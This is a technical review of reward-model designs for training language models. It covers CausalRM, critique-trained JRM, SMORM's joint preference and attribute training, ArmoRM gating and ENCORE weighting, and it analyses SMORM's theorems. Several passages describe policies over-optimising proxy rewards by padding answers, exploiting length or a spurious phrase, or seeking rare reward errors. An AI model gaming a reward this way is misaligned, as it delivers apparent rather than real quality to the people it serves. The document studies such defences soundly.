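C₁ and C₂ limit how much information each list can carry. During training, the model adds random noise to both lists, and these terms penalise it for making the numbers large or precise enough to stand out from the noise. After training, the developer keeps only the backbone, the first list and the reward head.

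### Does the adversarial head remove the right information?

The adversarial head is trained on the same preference labels as the reward head, so its training doesn't separate good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If labellers prefer long answers, length predicts their choices, and gradient reversal should push length out of the second list. The reconstruction head would then tend to push length into the first list, where the reward head can use it. Only the limit on the first list's capacity discourages this.

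Yang and colleagues prove that the right split can be recovered under certain conditions. One is that the first list has the same distribution across several environments in which the irrelevant features vary. But their training loss contains no information about environments, so it doesn't directly enforce this condition.

The experiments were more favourable than this reasoning suggests. In one, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was preferred 16 times out of 17. They then added the phrase to 30% of all test responses, where it did not indicate which response was preferred. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. CausalRM's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points,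 to 70.6%.

Accuracy on this test was 67.3% without the adversarial head and 46.0% without the limits on both lists, so the limits matter even more than the adversarial head. ODIN's method, adapted to target the phrase, reached 66.7%, which suggests that it can handle named features other than length. CausalRM did better without needing the feature to be named.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. In mathematics, they checked final answers against known solutions, which avoids the errors of a learned gold model. The starting policy answered 66.9% of problems correctly on familiar benchmarks. PPO raised this to 67.8% with an ordinary reward model and 74.0% with CausalRM. On unfamiliar benchmarks, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.1% with the ordinary model and 89.6% with CausalRM. The policies trained on the other reward models became less accurate, to varying degrees, as training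 continued. With CausalRM, the predicted reward and the policy's true accuracy followed a similar trend.

In dialogue, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy, lost 12.1% and tied the rest, with a language model as the judge. CausalRM also did better overall when two other language models were the judges.

These results are good evidence for the complete method, but they do not show how much the adversarial head contributes during optimisation. The researchers removed it only in tests on fixed response pairs, where accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.1% to 67.0% on familiar benchmarks and from 85.6% to 81.5% on unfamiliar ones.

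### A head that writes critiques

Preference labels record which response was preferred but not why. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a helper head to teach a reward model the reasons behind preferences. The reward model (JRM) judges edited images, and its backbone processes both images and text. One head scores an edit. The other learns to write a critique of the edit and isn't needed to produce a score.

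GPT-5 wrote critiques for 200,000 samples from an existing preference dataset. Its instructions included the edit's assigned score and asked it to justify that score by discussing particular regions of the image, how well the edit followed the instruction, or visual flaws. The joint loss is

0.3 × ranking loss + 0.7 × critique loss

The ranking loss resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the model predicts a mean and a spread for each score and averages the preference probability over both score distributions. This lets the model represent uncertainty where labels are inconsistent. The critique loss is the usual loss for predicting the next token. Its weight is much higher than GRM's, but the two weights are not comparable because the losses have different scales.

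The researchers trained versions with other kinds of text to find out what the critiques contributed. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of human preferences:

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Neutral captions | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques matched to the wrong samples | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
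| Full JRM | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Describing the images in neutral captions produced about half of the improvement, and the rest depended on evaluating them. GPT-5 could write useful critiques without seeing the score, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the images and instructions rather than from restating the label. Mismatched critiques made the model much worse than no text did, so the benefit does not come from text prediction alone.

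The critiques also raised the effective rank of the backbone's features, roughly the number of directions they use, from 47 to 92. This fits the idea that the backbone learned more distinctions. But captions alone raised the rank to 79 and gave only half the accuracy gain, so rank is not a reliable measure of a reward model's quality.

Yang and colleagues optimised a policy against JRM by training the image editor OmniGen2 with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for image generators. Its score on GEdit-Bench rose by 1.00, from 6.42 to 7.42, compared with 0.82 when they used the same reward model without critique training. On ImageEdit-Bench, it gained 0.50 with JRM and 0.23 without critique training. A stronger editor trained with JRM gained only 0.12 and 0.08 on the two benchmarks.

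This comparison isolates the effect of the critiques well, since the two reward models differed only in the text loss. JRM's reward and the GEdit-Bench scores rose together during training. However, the reward model without critiques also improved the editor, and the paper reports no case where JRM prevented a decline in quality. The experiment shows that JRM is a better reward, but not that it resists over-optimisation for longer.

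### Choosing between the four

| | Labels needed beyond preferences | Target | Tests under optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Response length, counted automatically | Length, or another named feature | PPO and ReMax, judged by GPT-4 and people at similar lengths |
| GRM | None | Damage to pretrained features | Best-of-n and PPO, with gold-score curves |
| CausalRM | None | Irrelevant features that nobody has named | PPO, with accuracy curves in mathematics and AI judges in dialogue |
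| JRM | 200,000 AI-written critiques | Reliance on shallow visual cues | Flow-GRPO, judged by benchmark scores |

All four methods have therefore been tested on more than held-out pairs. GRM and CausalRM have the most direct evidence on over-optimisation, because their experiments tracked true quality as the policy changed. CausalRM's mathematics experiments used a more trustworthy measure of quality than GRM's, but GRM is simpler to build and has fewer loss weights to tune.

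ODIN is the natural choice when a developer has already seen a policy exploit length or another feature that software can measure. GRM suits small preference datasets, where its advantage was largest, if the developer has the resources to tune the text weight. CausalRM is worth trying when the bias is unknown, but the developer should check that the split works by adding an artificial bias to the training data, as its designers did. JRM requires the most preparation, and its critiques can pass on GPT-5's blind spots.

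ODIN, GRM and CausalRM use no new information about which responses are better, so they can't correct systematic mistakes in the preference labels. JRM's critiques can correct these mistakes if the critiques' writer notices them. The numerical ratings that attribute heads learn to predict can also correct them.

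## Training one reward model on preferences and attribute scores

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (ICLR 2026) trains a reward model, SMORM, on preference pairs and attribute ratings at the same time. Both kinds of label update the shared backbone, so the ratings can change the preference score even if the developer leaves the attribute scores out of the reward.

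### What the two kinds of label record

Preference labels are quick to collect because annotators only have to choose between two answers, and the developers of Llama 2 reported using over a million such comparisons. But each label usually records only which answer won. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

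Attribute ratings are more detailed than preferences, but good ones are expensive. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people rate 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At first the raters agreed poorly, with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Clearer guidelines, extra raters and heavy filtering raised this to 0.791, but the team discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on coherence and complexity only reached about 0.43, so the heads for those attributes learn from much noisier targets.

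*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is 12 times as large because GPT-4 did the rating. It contains four responses to each of 63,967 prompts, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 followed a written guide to score each response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores. The researchers had it rate all four responses to a prompt together to keep the scores consistent.

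It is unclear whether HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback trains better attribute heads. The SMORM paper argues for HelpSteer2's human ratings because attribute heads on a 2B backbone scored 55.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 50.6 after training on UltraFeedback. But in its results with a 7B backbone, UltraFeedback led to the higher score, 76.3 compared with 66.0 for HelpSteer2.

Ratings also miss differences that people notice when they compare responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences between the responses in HelpSteer2. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

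The researchers then compared the two kinds of training on closely matched data. With a 70B backbone, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. A Bradley-Terry model scored 92.7 with a loss that gave more weight to stronger preferences, and 91.5 with an unweighted loss. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted preferences gave 93.7. Sampling error on this benchmark is roughly half a point, so the gain from combining them is only modest evidence that the two kinds of label complement each other. A model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4, so adding attributes does not always improve accuracy.

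Developers without ratings can still use preference pairs to train a model that scores responses one at a time on a fixed scale. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write a judgement of a single response, ending in a score. Training rewards a judgement of the preferred response if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and a judgement of the rejected response if its score is below the preferred response's average. The 8B version scored 78.7% on RM-Bench, against 70.3% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data, but did slightly worse on RewardBench (84.3% against 86.3%). Writing a judgement for every response also takes far more compute than scoring it with a linear head.

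### When pairwise losses help

Even when a developer has ratings, there are two ways to train on them. A pointwise loss compares each predicted score s with its rating r:

(s − r)²

A pairwise loss compares the difference between two predictions for the same prompt with the difference between their ratings:

((s₁ − s₂) − (r₁ − r₂))²

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed which loss leads to better choices between responses. They assumed that each response's true reward is the sum of a part that the model can learn and an offset that depends only on the prompt.

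Suppose raters deduct a point from every answer to a hard question. This doesn't affect the pairwise loss, because both answers being compared lose the same point. But the pointwise loss trains the model to predict the lowered scores, and if hard questions tend to get technical answers, the model may learn to penalise technical vocabulary. It could then score a technical answer below a worse, less technical one.

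Absolute ratings are more useful when responses to the same prompt rarely differ in the quality that matters. If 98 out of 100 questions have either two correct answers or two incorrect ones, a model trained with a pairwise loss can learn about correctness from only two questions, while one trained with a pointwise loss can learn from all 100. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the pointwise loss did better when there was no offset, but the pairwise loss overtook it as the offset grew. Neither loss has the better error bound in every case in their analysis of linear models.

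They also trained linear scorers on a Llama model's frozen hidden states, using 800 prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. The pairwise scorer chose better responses according to all three models once each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512, it lost 10% to 24% less reward by not choosing the best response. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt and UltraFeedback has four, so the experiment does not show which loss suits those datasets.

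SMORM trains one reward model on both preferences and attribute scores. Its preference loss doesn't change if a constant is added to every reward for the same prompt, while its attribute losses fit the model to absolute ratings. The paper's theory supports this combination only indirectly, because it compares two squared-error losses. The paper leaves analysis of the Bradley-Terry loss to future work.

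### The joint loss

SMORM has one linear preference head and one linear head for each attribute. Its loss is

−log σ(w · h₁ − w · h₂) + λ × sum over attributes of (vⱼ · h − rⱼ)²

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, where w is the preference head's weight vector and h₁ and h₂ are the feature vectors of the preferred and rejected responses. In the second term, h is the feature vector of a rated response, vⱼ is the weight vector of attribute head j, and rⱼ is the rating that head should predict. Training averages the first term over preference pairs and the second over rated responses. λ defaults to 1.

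The pair from the earlier example has scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.37. A separate response has ratings of 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, and the heads predict 2.5 and 2.3. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09, and adding them to the Bradley-Terry loss gives a total loss of 0.71.

With λ set to 1, the attribute term can have much more influence than the preference term. If the attribute heads start by predicting zero, their squared errors on HelpSteer2 add up to about 42 per response, while the preference loss is 0.69 for a pair of responses the model scores equally. Most of the 42 comes from the average ratings, which range from 1.7 for complexity to 3.6 for coherence. Subtracting each attribute's average rating before training reduces the sum to about 4.7. Some code averages the squared errors over the five attributes instead of adding them, which would divide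 either sum by five. A developer who copies the published weight should therefore check how the code scales the loss.

### The training loop

One way to implement the joint loss is to repeat four steps:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs, run both responses in each pair through the backbone, and calculate the Bradley-Terry loss from the preference head's scores.
2. Draw a batch of rated responses, run them through the same backbone, and calculate the squared errors of the attribute heads.
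3. Add the two losses, multiplying the second by λ.
4. Update the backbone and all the heads using the gradient of the total.

The two datasets do not need to share any prompts or responses, because no term in the loss requires both kinds of label for the same response. The SMORM paper combines Unified-Feedback preferences with ratings from HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. In another experiment, the researchers kept only the HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in the preference data, so the ratings added new labels but no new text. They also tried making preference pairs from the ratings, which lets a developer train both kinds of head on one dataset.

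| Setting | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Backbones | Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, both instruction-tuned |
| Loss weight | 1.0 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a cosine schedule |
| Warm-up | First 3% of training |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Optimiser | AdamW |
| Training time for 40,000 samples | About 16 GPU-hours on H100s |

If each step uses 16 pairs and 16 rated responses, one pass through 40,000 pairs takes 2,500 steps. In that time, training goes through HelpSteer2 about twice. The attribute heads may therefore overfit before the preference head, so it makes sense to track each head's validation loss separately.

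The researchers tested SMORM with the same four loss weights as GRM, from 0.01 to 10. On RewardBench, both kinds of head generally beat versions trained separately, but the attribute heads did slightly worse at a weight of 0.01, as did the preference head at 10. This suggests that the weight does not need to be chosen precisely, at least for accuracy on fixed pairs of responses.

### How one head's error changes another head's score

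The heads affect one another through the features they share. In a simplified example, one training step changes a response's feature vector h directly and leaves the heads fixed. The preference head has weights w = (1, 0), an attribute head has weights v = (0.6, 0.8), and the attribute head's prediction is 1 below the true rating.

The gradient of the squared error with respect to h is

2 × (prediction − rating) × v = 2 × (−1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6)

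Gradient descent moves h in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, h changes by (0.12, 0.16). The attribute prediction rises by 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.2, which corrects a fifth of the error. The preference score rises by 1 × 0.12 + 0 × 0.16 = 0.12, although this step used no preference label.

In general, the preference score changes by

2 × step size × (rating − prediction) × (w · v)

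The direction of the change depends on the angle between the heads' weights:

| Attribute head's weights | w · v | Change in preference score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | +0.12 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.12 |

If the response deserves a higher preference score, the attribute head with a positive dot product helps, the orthogonal one has no effect and the opposed one does harm. But a positive dot product can also do harm. If the attribute is verbosity and the preference head already favours long answers, correcting an underestimate of verbosity will raise a long answer's preference score further.

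Preference labels change attribute predictions in the same way. When the model gives both responses in a pair the same reward, a step of 0.1 moves the preferred response's features by 0.1 × 0.5 × w = (0.05, 0) and the rejected response's features by the opposite amount. The first attribute head's prediction rises by 0.03 for the preferred response and falls by 0.03 for the rejected one, so the gap between them widens by 0.06. A large set of preference pairs can therefore help train attribute heads that have few ratings, if people tend to prefer higher-rated responses. The paper's theorems also assume that preferences and attribute ratings are positively related overall.

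Heads usually start with random weights, which are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, so little transfers between heads at first. As training continues, their weights tend to point in more similar directions if their labels depend on the same features. In HelpSteer2, the correlation with helpfulness ratings is 0.94 for correctness ratings but only 0.06 for verbosity ratings. A correctness head is therefore likely to transfer much more than a verbosity head to a preference head that tracks helpfulness, but correctness ratings also add less information beyond the helpfulness ratings.

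An orthogonal head can still be useful over many steps. In the example, its error changes the second feature, which the preference head currently ignores but could learn to use. Wang, Dong and colleagues similarly suggest that learning to predict verbosity ratings helps a reward model separate verbosity from overall quality.

Real feature vectors cannot change independently, because a gradient step updates the backbone's parameters and so changes the features of many responses at once. The effect on a response from the other dataset may be much smaller than 0.12, or negative, and orthogonal heads may affect each other slightly. If the backbone is frozen, training one head does not affect the other.

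Some other mutual-learning methods train two networks side by side and penalise each for disagreeing with the other's predictions. If one gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the penalty pulls both towards the middle, even though the first was closer to correct. SMORM, ArmoRM (a multi-head model from Wang, Xiong and colleagues), ODIN and GRM have no such penalty. SMORM can therefore give a response a high score for verbosity and a low one for preference without the loss penalising the difference.

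### Turning several heads into one reward

Policy optimisation needs a single reward, and the SMORM paper uses four ways to get one:

- the preference score alone (SMORM-F)
- the mean of the attribute scores (SMORM-L)
- the average of the preference and attribute scores (SMORM-M)
- a weighted sum of the attribute scores, with weights from a learned gating network

Using the preference score alone is simplest. The attribute heads are then helper heads, which the developer can discard after training. In the paper's tests, the preference score alone worked about as well as the average of both kinds of score.

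The attribute mean treats every attribute as equally desirable. This is a problem for HelpSteer2, where a high verbosity rating means only that a response is wordy. Consider two invented responses:

| | Concise | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Correctness | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Coherence | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Complexity | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Verbosity | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| HelpSteer2's weighted score | 7.0 | 6.3 |

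The padded response has the higher mean despite being less helpful, correct and coherent. A policy optimised against the mean gains 0.2 for each extra point of verbosity, even when the extra words add nothing. Wang, Dong and colleagues instead used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, which ranks the concise response higher. They chose the weights that best separated good and bad responses to RewardBench prompts, so RewardBench is no longer a fair test of that score.

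When the preference and attribute scores are averaged, the preference score can dominate, because the attribute heads predict ratings with a fixed range and a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed range. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* produced scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench responses. If a preference head with that range scores one response 10 points higher than another, and the attribute mean scores it 1 point lower, the average still ranks it higher. Dividing each score by its standard deviation on a validation set gives the two comparable influence.

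### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights treat a request for dangerous instructions in the same way as a calculus question. ArmoRM uses a gating network to choose different weights for each prompt. It has 19 attribute heads, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues built it in four stages:

1. They took the backbone of an existing 8B Bradley-Terry reward model and froze it.
2. They fitted the 19 heads to ratings from eight datasets. Since the backbone was frozen, they could save its feature vectors once and fit the heads by linear regression on a CPU.
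3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, choosing the multiple so that the result had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.
4. They trained the gating network on ten preference datasets using the Bradley-Terry loss, with the backbone and heads still frozen.

The gating network takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt as input. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected attribute scores.

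Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a full answer scores 0.1 and 0.8. For a dangerous request, the network might give safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, so the refusal would get a total of 0.69 and the full answer 0.31. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the refusal would get 0.27 and the full answer 0.73. The policy cannot change the weights by changing its response, because the network takes only the prompt as input. If the network also took the response as input, a policy might learn to write text that shifted weight towards whichever attributes were easiest to exploit.

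The verbosity correction is necessary because most of the attribute scores rise with verbosity and the weights cannot be negative. But it removes only the overall correlation with verbosity on one dataset, so the reward model may still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, as with ODIN's length loss.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the gating network rather than the attribute heads or the additional data. ArmoRM also does not use mutual learning, because the preference labels in the last stage can change only the weights on the heads' scores. The SMORM paper adds a similar gating network to the attribute heads, but only after joint training on preferences and attribute scores has updated the backbone.

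Prompt-dependent weights also make the reward harder to analyse. An ordinary linear head's score always rises along the same direction in feature space, but ArmoRM's direction changes with the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models' internals, therefore either analyses each head separately or uses the plain average of the 19 heads as an approximation.

### Giving less weight to high-entropy rules

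A simpler method sets fixed weights from the ratings alone. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with ten heads, one for each safety rule, such as avoiding discrimination. A 70B Llama model rated the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs against each rule. The researchers then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

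Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to

exp(−Hₖ/2)

where Hₖ is the rule's entropy in nats. If one rule gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another, its entropy is 0.33. A rule that uses five ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. With only these two rules, the weights would be 0.66 and 0.34.

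This raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks to 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a gating network like ArmoRM's. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on the other four changed by no more than two points. Li and colleagues did not optimise a policy against the reward, so the method's effect on over-optimisation is unknown.

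A low-entropy rule can also be uninformative. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, but it cannot tell responses apart. A perfect rule, which gives every preferred response a 1 and every rejected response a 0, has an entropy of 0.69 and gets a smaller weight. Li and colleagues prove that high-entropy rules would get almost no weight under the Bradley-Terry loss, but the proof assumes that such rules do not rate better responses higher. The link between low entropy and informativeness may hold for safety rules, because violations are rare and easy to recognise, but it could fail for attributes such as helpfulness, where a wide spread of ratings is useful.

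A developer who trains SMORM already has preference pairs and can hold some out to check how accurately each head ranks responses. Fitting one weight per head to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss takes only slightly more compute than calculating entropies, and directly measures how useful each head is for predicting preferences.

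## Whether theory shows that joint training resists over-optimisation

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* gives two theorems in support of SMORM, but neither limits how far a policy can raise its proxy reward without improving its responses. Under Theorem 1, a response with a high preference score must also have a fairly high average attribute score. Under Theorem 2, training on both preference and attribute labels makes each head more accurate than training on one kind alone. The researchers published the proofs in July 2025, and the same theoretical claims appear in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version.

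### Theorem 1: a bound between two heads

As before, w is the preference head's weight vector and h is a response's feature vector. Write v for the average of the attribute heads' weight vectors, so that v · h is the mean attribute score. Theorem 1 is the inequality

v · h ≥ c (w · h) − ε

for every response, where c and ε are constants. If c were 0.3 and ε were 0.2, a preference score of 2 would guarantee a mean attribute score of at least 0.4.

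The theorem has three conditions. No feature vector can be longer than some limit B. The features must vary in every direction, in both the preference data and the rated data. And the attribute heads, taken together, must not score rejected responses higher than preferred ones on average. The researchers describe this last condition as a positive covariance between ratings and preference scores, but their formula uses the average margin by which the attribute heads score preferred responses above rejected ones, and a developer can measure that margin directly.

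The proof has four steps:

1. Replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error, which gives both kinds of head an exact formula.
2. Split v into a multiple of w and a remainder, v = cw + e. Choose c so that the remainder favours neither preferred nor rejected responses on average. This makes c the attribute heads' average margin divided by the preference head's average margin.
3. Multiply by h, which gives v · h = c (w · h) + e · h.
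4. Use the limit on the length of h to show that e · h can never fall below −ε.

Everything therefore depends on the size of the remainder. With one attribute head, the proof sets

ε = (B/√λ) × s

Here Δh is the difference between the two feature vectors in a preference pair, s is the root-mean-square value of e · Δh over the pairs, and λ is the mean squared difference along the direction in which the paired vectors differ least.

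The proof contains two small errors. First, it divides ε by K when averaging over K attributes, although the argument only justifies dividing by √K. This does not affect the theorem, which leaves ε undivided. Second, the proof assumes c is positive, but the conditions allow it to be zero, in which case the preference score provides no guarantee.

### When ε is too large to matter

Any two bounded scores satisfy an inequality of this form if ε is large enough. Suppose a preference score always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and an attribute score between −1 and 1. With c = 1 and ε = 1.5, the inequality only requires the attribute score to be at least −1 for the most preferred response, which is always true, even if the two scores are unrelated.

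The formula can easily give a larger ε than that. Suppose there are three features, relevance, accuracy and formality, each between −1 and 1. The two responses in a preference pair typically differ by 1 in relevance, 1 in accuracy and 0.1 in formality, and these differences are uncorrelated. Preferred responses are 0.5 more relevant on average but no more accurate or formal. The squared-error preference head then has weights (0.5, 0, 0). The attribute ratings equal half the relevance plus half the accuracy, so the attribute head has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0).

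This gives c = 1, and the remainder is half the accuracy. The limit B is √3, √λ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, so ε is 8.66. Compare two responses with a formality of zero:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Preference score | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Theorem's lower bound on the attribute score | −8.2 | −8.4 |
| Lower bound with the smallest valid ε, 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
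| Actual attribute score | 0 | 0.8 |

The theorem's lower bounds on the attribute scores are useless because they are no higher than −1, and no score can be below −1 anyway. The bounds are this low because the formality attribute, which neither head uses, makes λ small, and this multiplies ε by ten.

Response A also has a higher lower bound on its attribute score than B, but a lower attribute score. The SMORM paper correctly derives that a higher preference score implies a higher lower bound, and treats this as a way for the preference head to guide the attribute heads' decisions. But a higher lower bound does not imply a higher score, even with the best possible ε.

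The paper reports no value of ε for a trained model, but its justification for the second condition suggests that the value would be very large. The researchers argue that features vary in every direction because the feature space has more dimensions than the data's intrinsic rank. But if the space has more dimensions than that rank, the features should barely vary in some directions, which puts λ close to zero. B must also be at least as large as the length of the longest feature vector of any response, and Hong and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry training makes these lengths vary more.

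Instead of using the formula, a developer can take a sample of responses and subtract c times each response's preference score from its mean attribute score. The size of the most negative result is the smallest ε that works for that sample. The responses to test are those from a partly optimised policy.

### The change of loss

The researchers begin the proof by replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with (w · Δh − 1)². They argue that both losses produce weight vectors in the same direction, but this is false in general.

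Suppose half the preference pairs differ only in accuracy, by 1 unit, and the other half differ only in safety, by 1 unit. People choose the more accurate response 73.1% of the time and the safer one 98.2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss gives accuracy a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 4. The squared error gives each feature a weight of 2p − 1, where p is the share of people choosing the better response, so the weights are 0.46 and 0.96. If one new response is 3 units more accurate and 1 unit less safe than another, the Bradley-Terry head scores it 1 point lower, while the squared-error head scores it 0.42 points higher.

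The researchers cite *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) for this step. *Classification as Direction Recovery* (Vijaykumar and Reich, 2022) restates that paper's result as a limit on how many extra classification mistakes can come from a given excess loss. But this limit does not show that different losses give linear weights in the same direction.

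Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that a wrongly chosen convex loss still recovers the right direction if the features meet a symmetry condition. The condition is that, given the true score, the expected value of any other linear combination of the features is a linear function of that score. This holds for normal distributions and other elliptically symmetric ones, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, but not for the pairs in the example above.

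Vijaykumar and Reich also tested what happens without such symmetry. With two independent, uniformly distributed features, neither squared nor logistic loss reliably led to the best linear classifier. *Inference In High-dimensional Single-Index Models Under Symmetric Designs* (2019) gives the resulting error for squared loss as

Σ⁻¹ × average of (y − β · x)x

where x is the feature vector, Σ its covariance matrix, y the label and β the correct weights on a suitable scale. The error is zero under elliptical symmetry and need not be otherwise. In SMORM's favour, Duan and Li (1991), in *Slicing Regression*, found for a related estimator that the error is small when the features are nearly elliptical. Nobody has checked whether SMORM's feature differences are.

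The mistake has little effect on Theorem 1, because the remaining steps work for any two linear heads on the same bounded features. Keeping the Bradley-Terry head and defining c as the ratio of average margins fixes the proof. But this repair also shows that the theorem has little to do with joint training.

### Why Theorem 1 does not favour joint training

The proof does not use the fact that both losses shaped the features. A developer could train an ordinary reward model, freeze its backbone, fit attribute heads to the frozen features and obtain the same inequality with different constants. The theorem would support joint training only if it showed that joint training gives a larger c or a smaller ε.

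The researchers attempt a comparison. They argue that without a trained attribute head, a matrix called C_M is zero, so c is zero and the guarantee disappears. But C_M is the average product of the features and the ratings, so it depends on the data and the backbone. Leaving out the attribute head means there is no attribute score to bound, but it does not make C_M zero.

The inequality also compares two learned scores, neither of which is true quality. If both heads score padded answers too highly, padding raises both scores and the inequality still holds. The mean also rewards verbosity, so a policy could meet the lower bound by writing more words while correctness fell.

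The remainder ε is zero when the mean attribute score is an exact multiple of the preference score. The bound is then as tight as possible, but averaging the two scores adds no information, and a response that wrongly gets a high score from one head also gets one from the other. This may partly explain why the preference score alone worked about as well as the average of both in the paper's tests.

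### Lemma 1: from squared error to preferences

Theorem 2 concerns squared error, while preference training concerns pairs. Lemma 1 connects them. If MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted scores, the lemma limits the average error in the predicted preference probability to

¼ √(2 × MSE)

The ¼ in the lemma is the steepest slope of the curve that turns a score difference into a probability. The 2 is correct only if the errors on the two responses do not tend to have opposite signs. Suppose the true scores of the two responses are −0.5 and 0.5, and the model predicts 0.5 and −0.5. The errors are +1 and −1, so the MSE is 1 and the lemma's limit on the probability error is 0.35. The actual error is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Replacing the 2 with a 4 corrects the lemma and gives a limit of ½√MSE.

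Even the corrected version is an average over the training distribution, so it is a weak safeguard against a policy that finds rare errors. A reward model that overrates one response in 10,000 by 10 points and scores the rest perfectly has an MSE of 0.01, so its average probability error is at most 0.05. A policy that learned to produce the overrated response every time would still score 10 points too high.

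### Theorem 2: more labels, more information

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels determines a model's parameters. If a small change in a parameter would make the observed labels much less likely, the labels carry a lot of information about it. When the labels are predictions plus independent, normally distributed noise, each label contributes

(change in the prediction per unit change in the parameter)² / noise variance

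In a simple example, the backbone has one parameter, θ, and the preference head predicts θ itself. There are 100 labels with a noise variance of 1, so the information about θ is 100, and with enough data the variance of the best estimate is 1/100 = 0.01. If we add an attribute head that predicts 0.5θ, with 100 equally noisy ratings, each rating contributes 0.25 to the information. The total rises to 125 and the variance falls to 0.008.

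The proof of Theorem 2 generalises this example to a large network, where the information is a matrix with a row and column for each parameter. The researchers split the squared error of a head into three parts:

MSE = bias² + estimation variance + label noise

They treat the bias as approximately zero, on the grounds that the network is flexible and well trained. Label noise does not depend on how the model is trained. Extra heads can only add information, so they reduce the estimation variance and therefore the total error. They conclude that both heads become strictly more accurate.

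The proof does not establish that extra labels strictly reduce the variance. The researchers show that the attribute heads add information along the preference head's gradient, which is the direction in parameter space that changes its score fastest, and then conclude that the heads add information in every direction. But an added information matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0, for example, adds information about the first parameter and none about the second. HelpSteer2's 106,810 ratings can add information in at most that many directions, while the smaller backbone has about 2 billion parameters. This objection does not rule out the weaker conclusion that extra labels never increase the variance.

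The proof's result would not hold for SMORM as it is actually trained. The proof divides each head's contribution by its noise variance, so noisier ratings count for less, whereas the actual loss gives every attribute the same weight. Suppose two independent measurements of the same quantity have variances of 1 and 9. Weighting them by the inverse of their variances gives a variance of 0.9, slightly better than using the good measurement alone. A plain average has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, which is much worse. Including coherence and complexity could similarly make the estimate worse, because HelpSteer2's raters agreed poorly on them.

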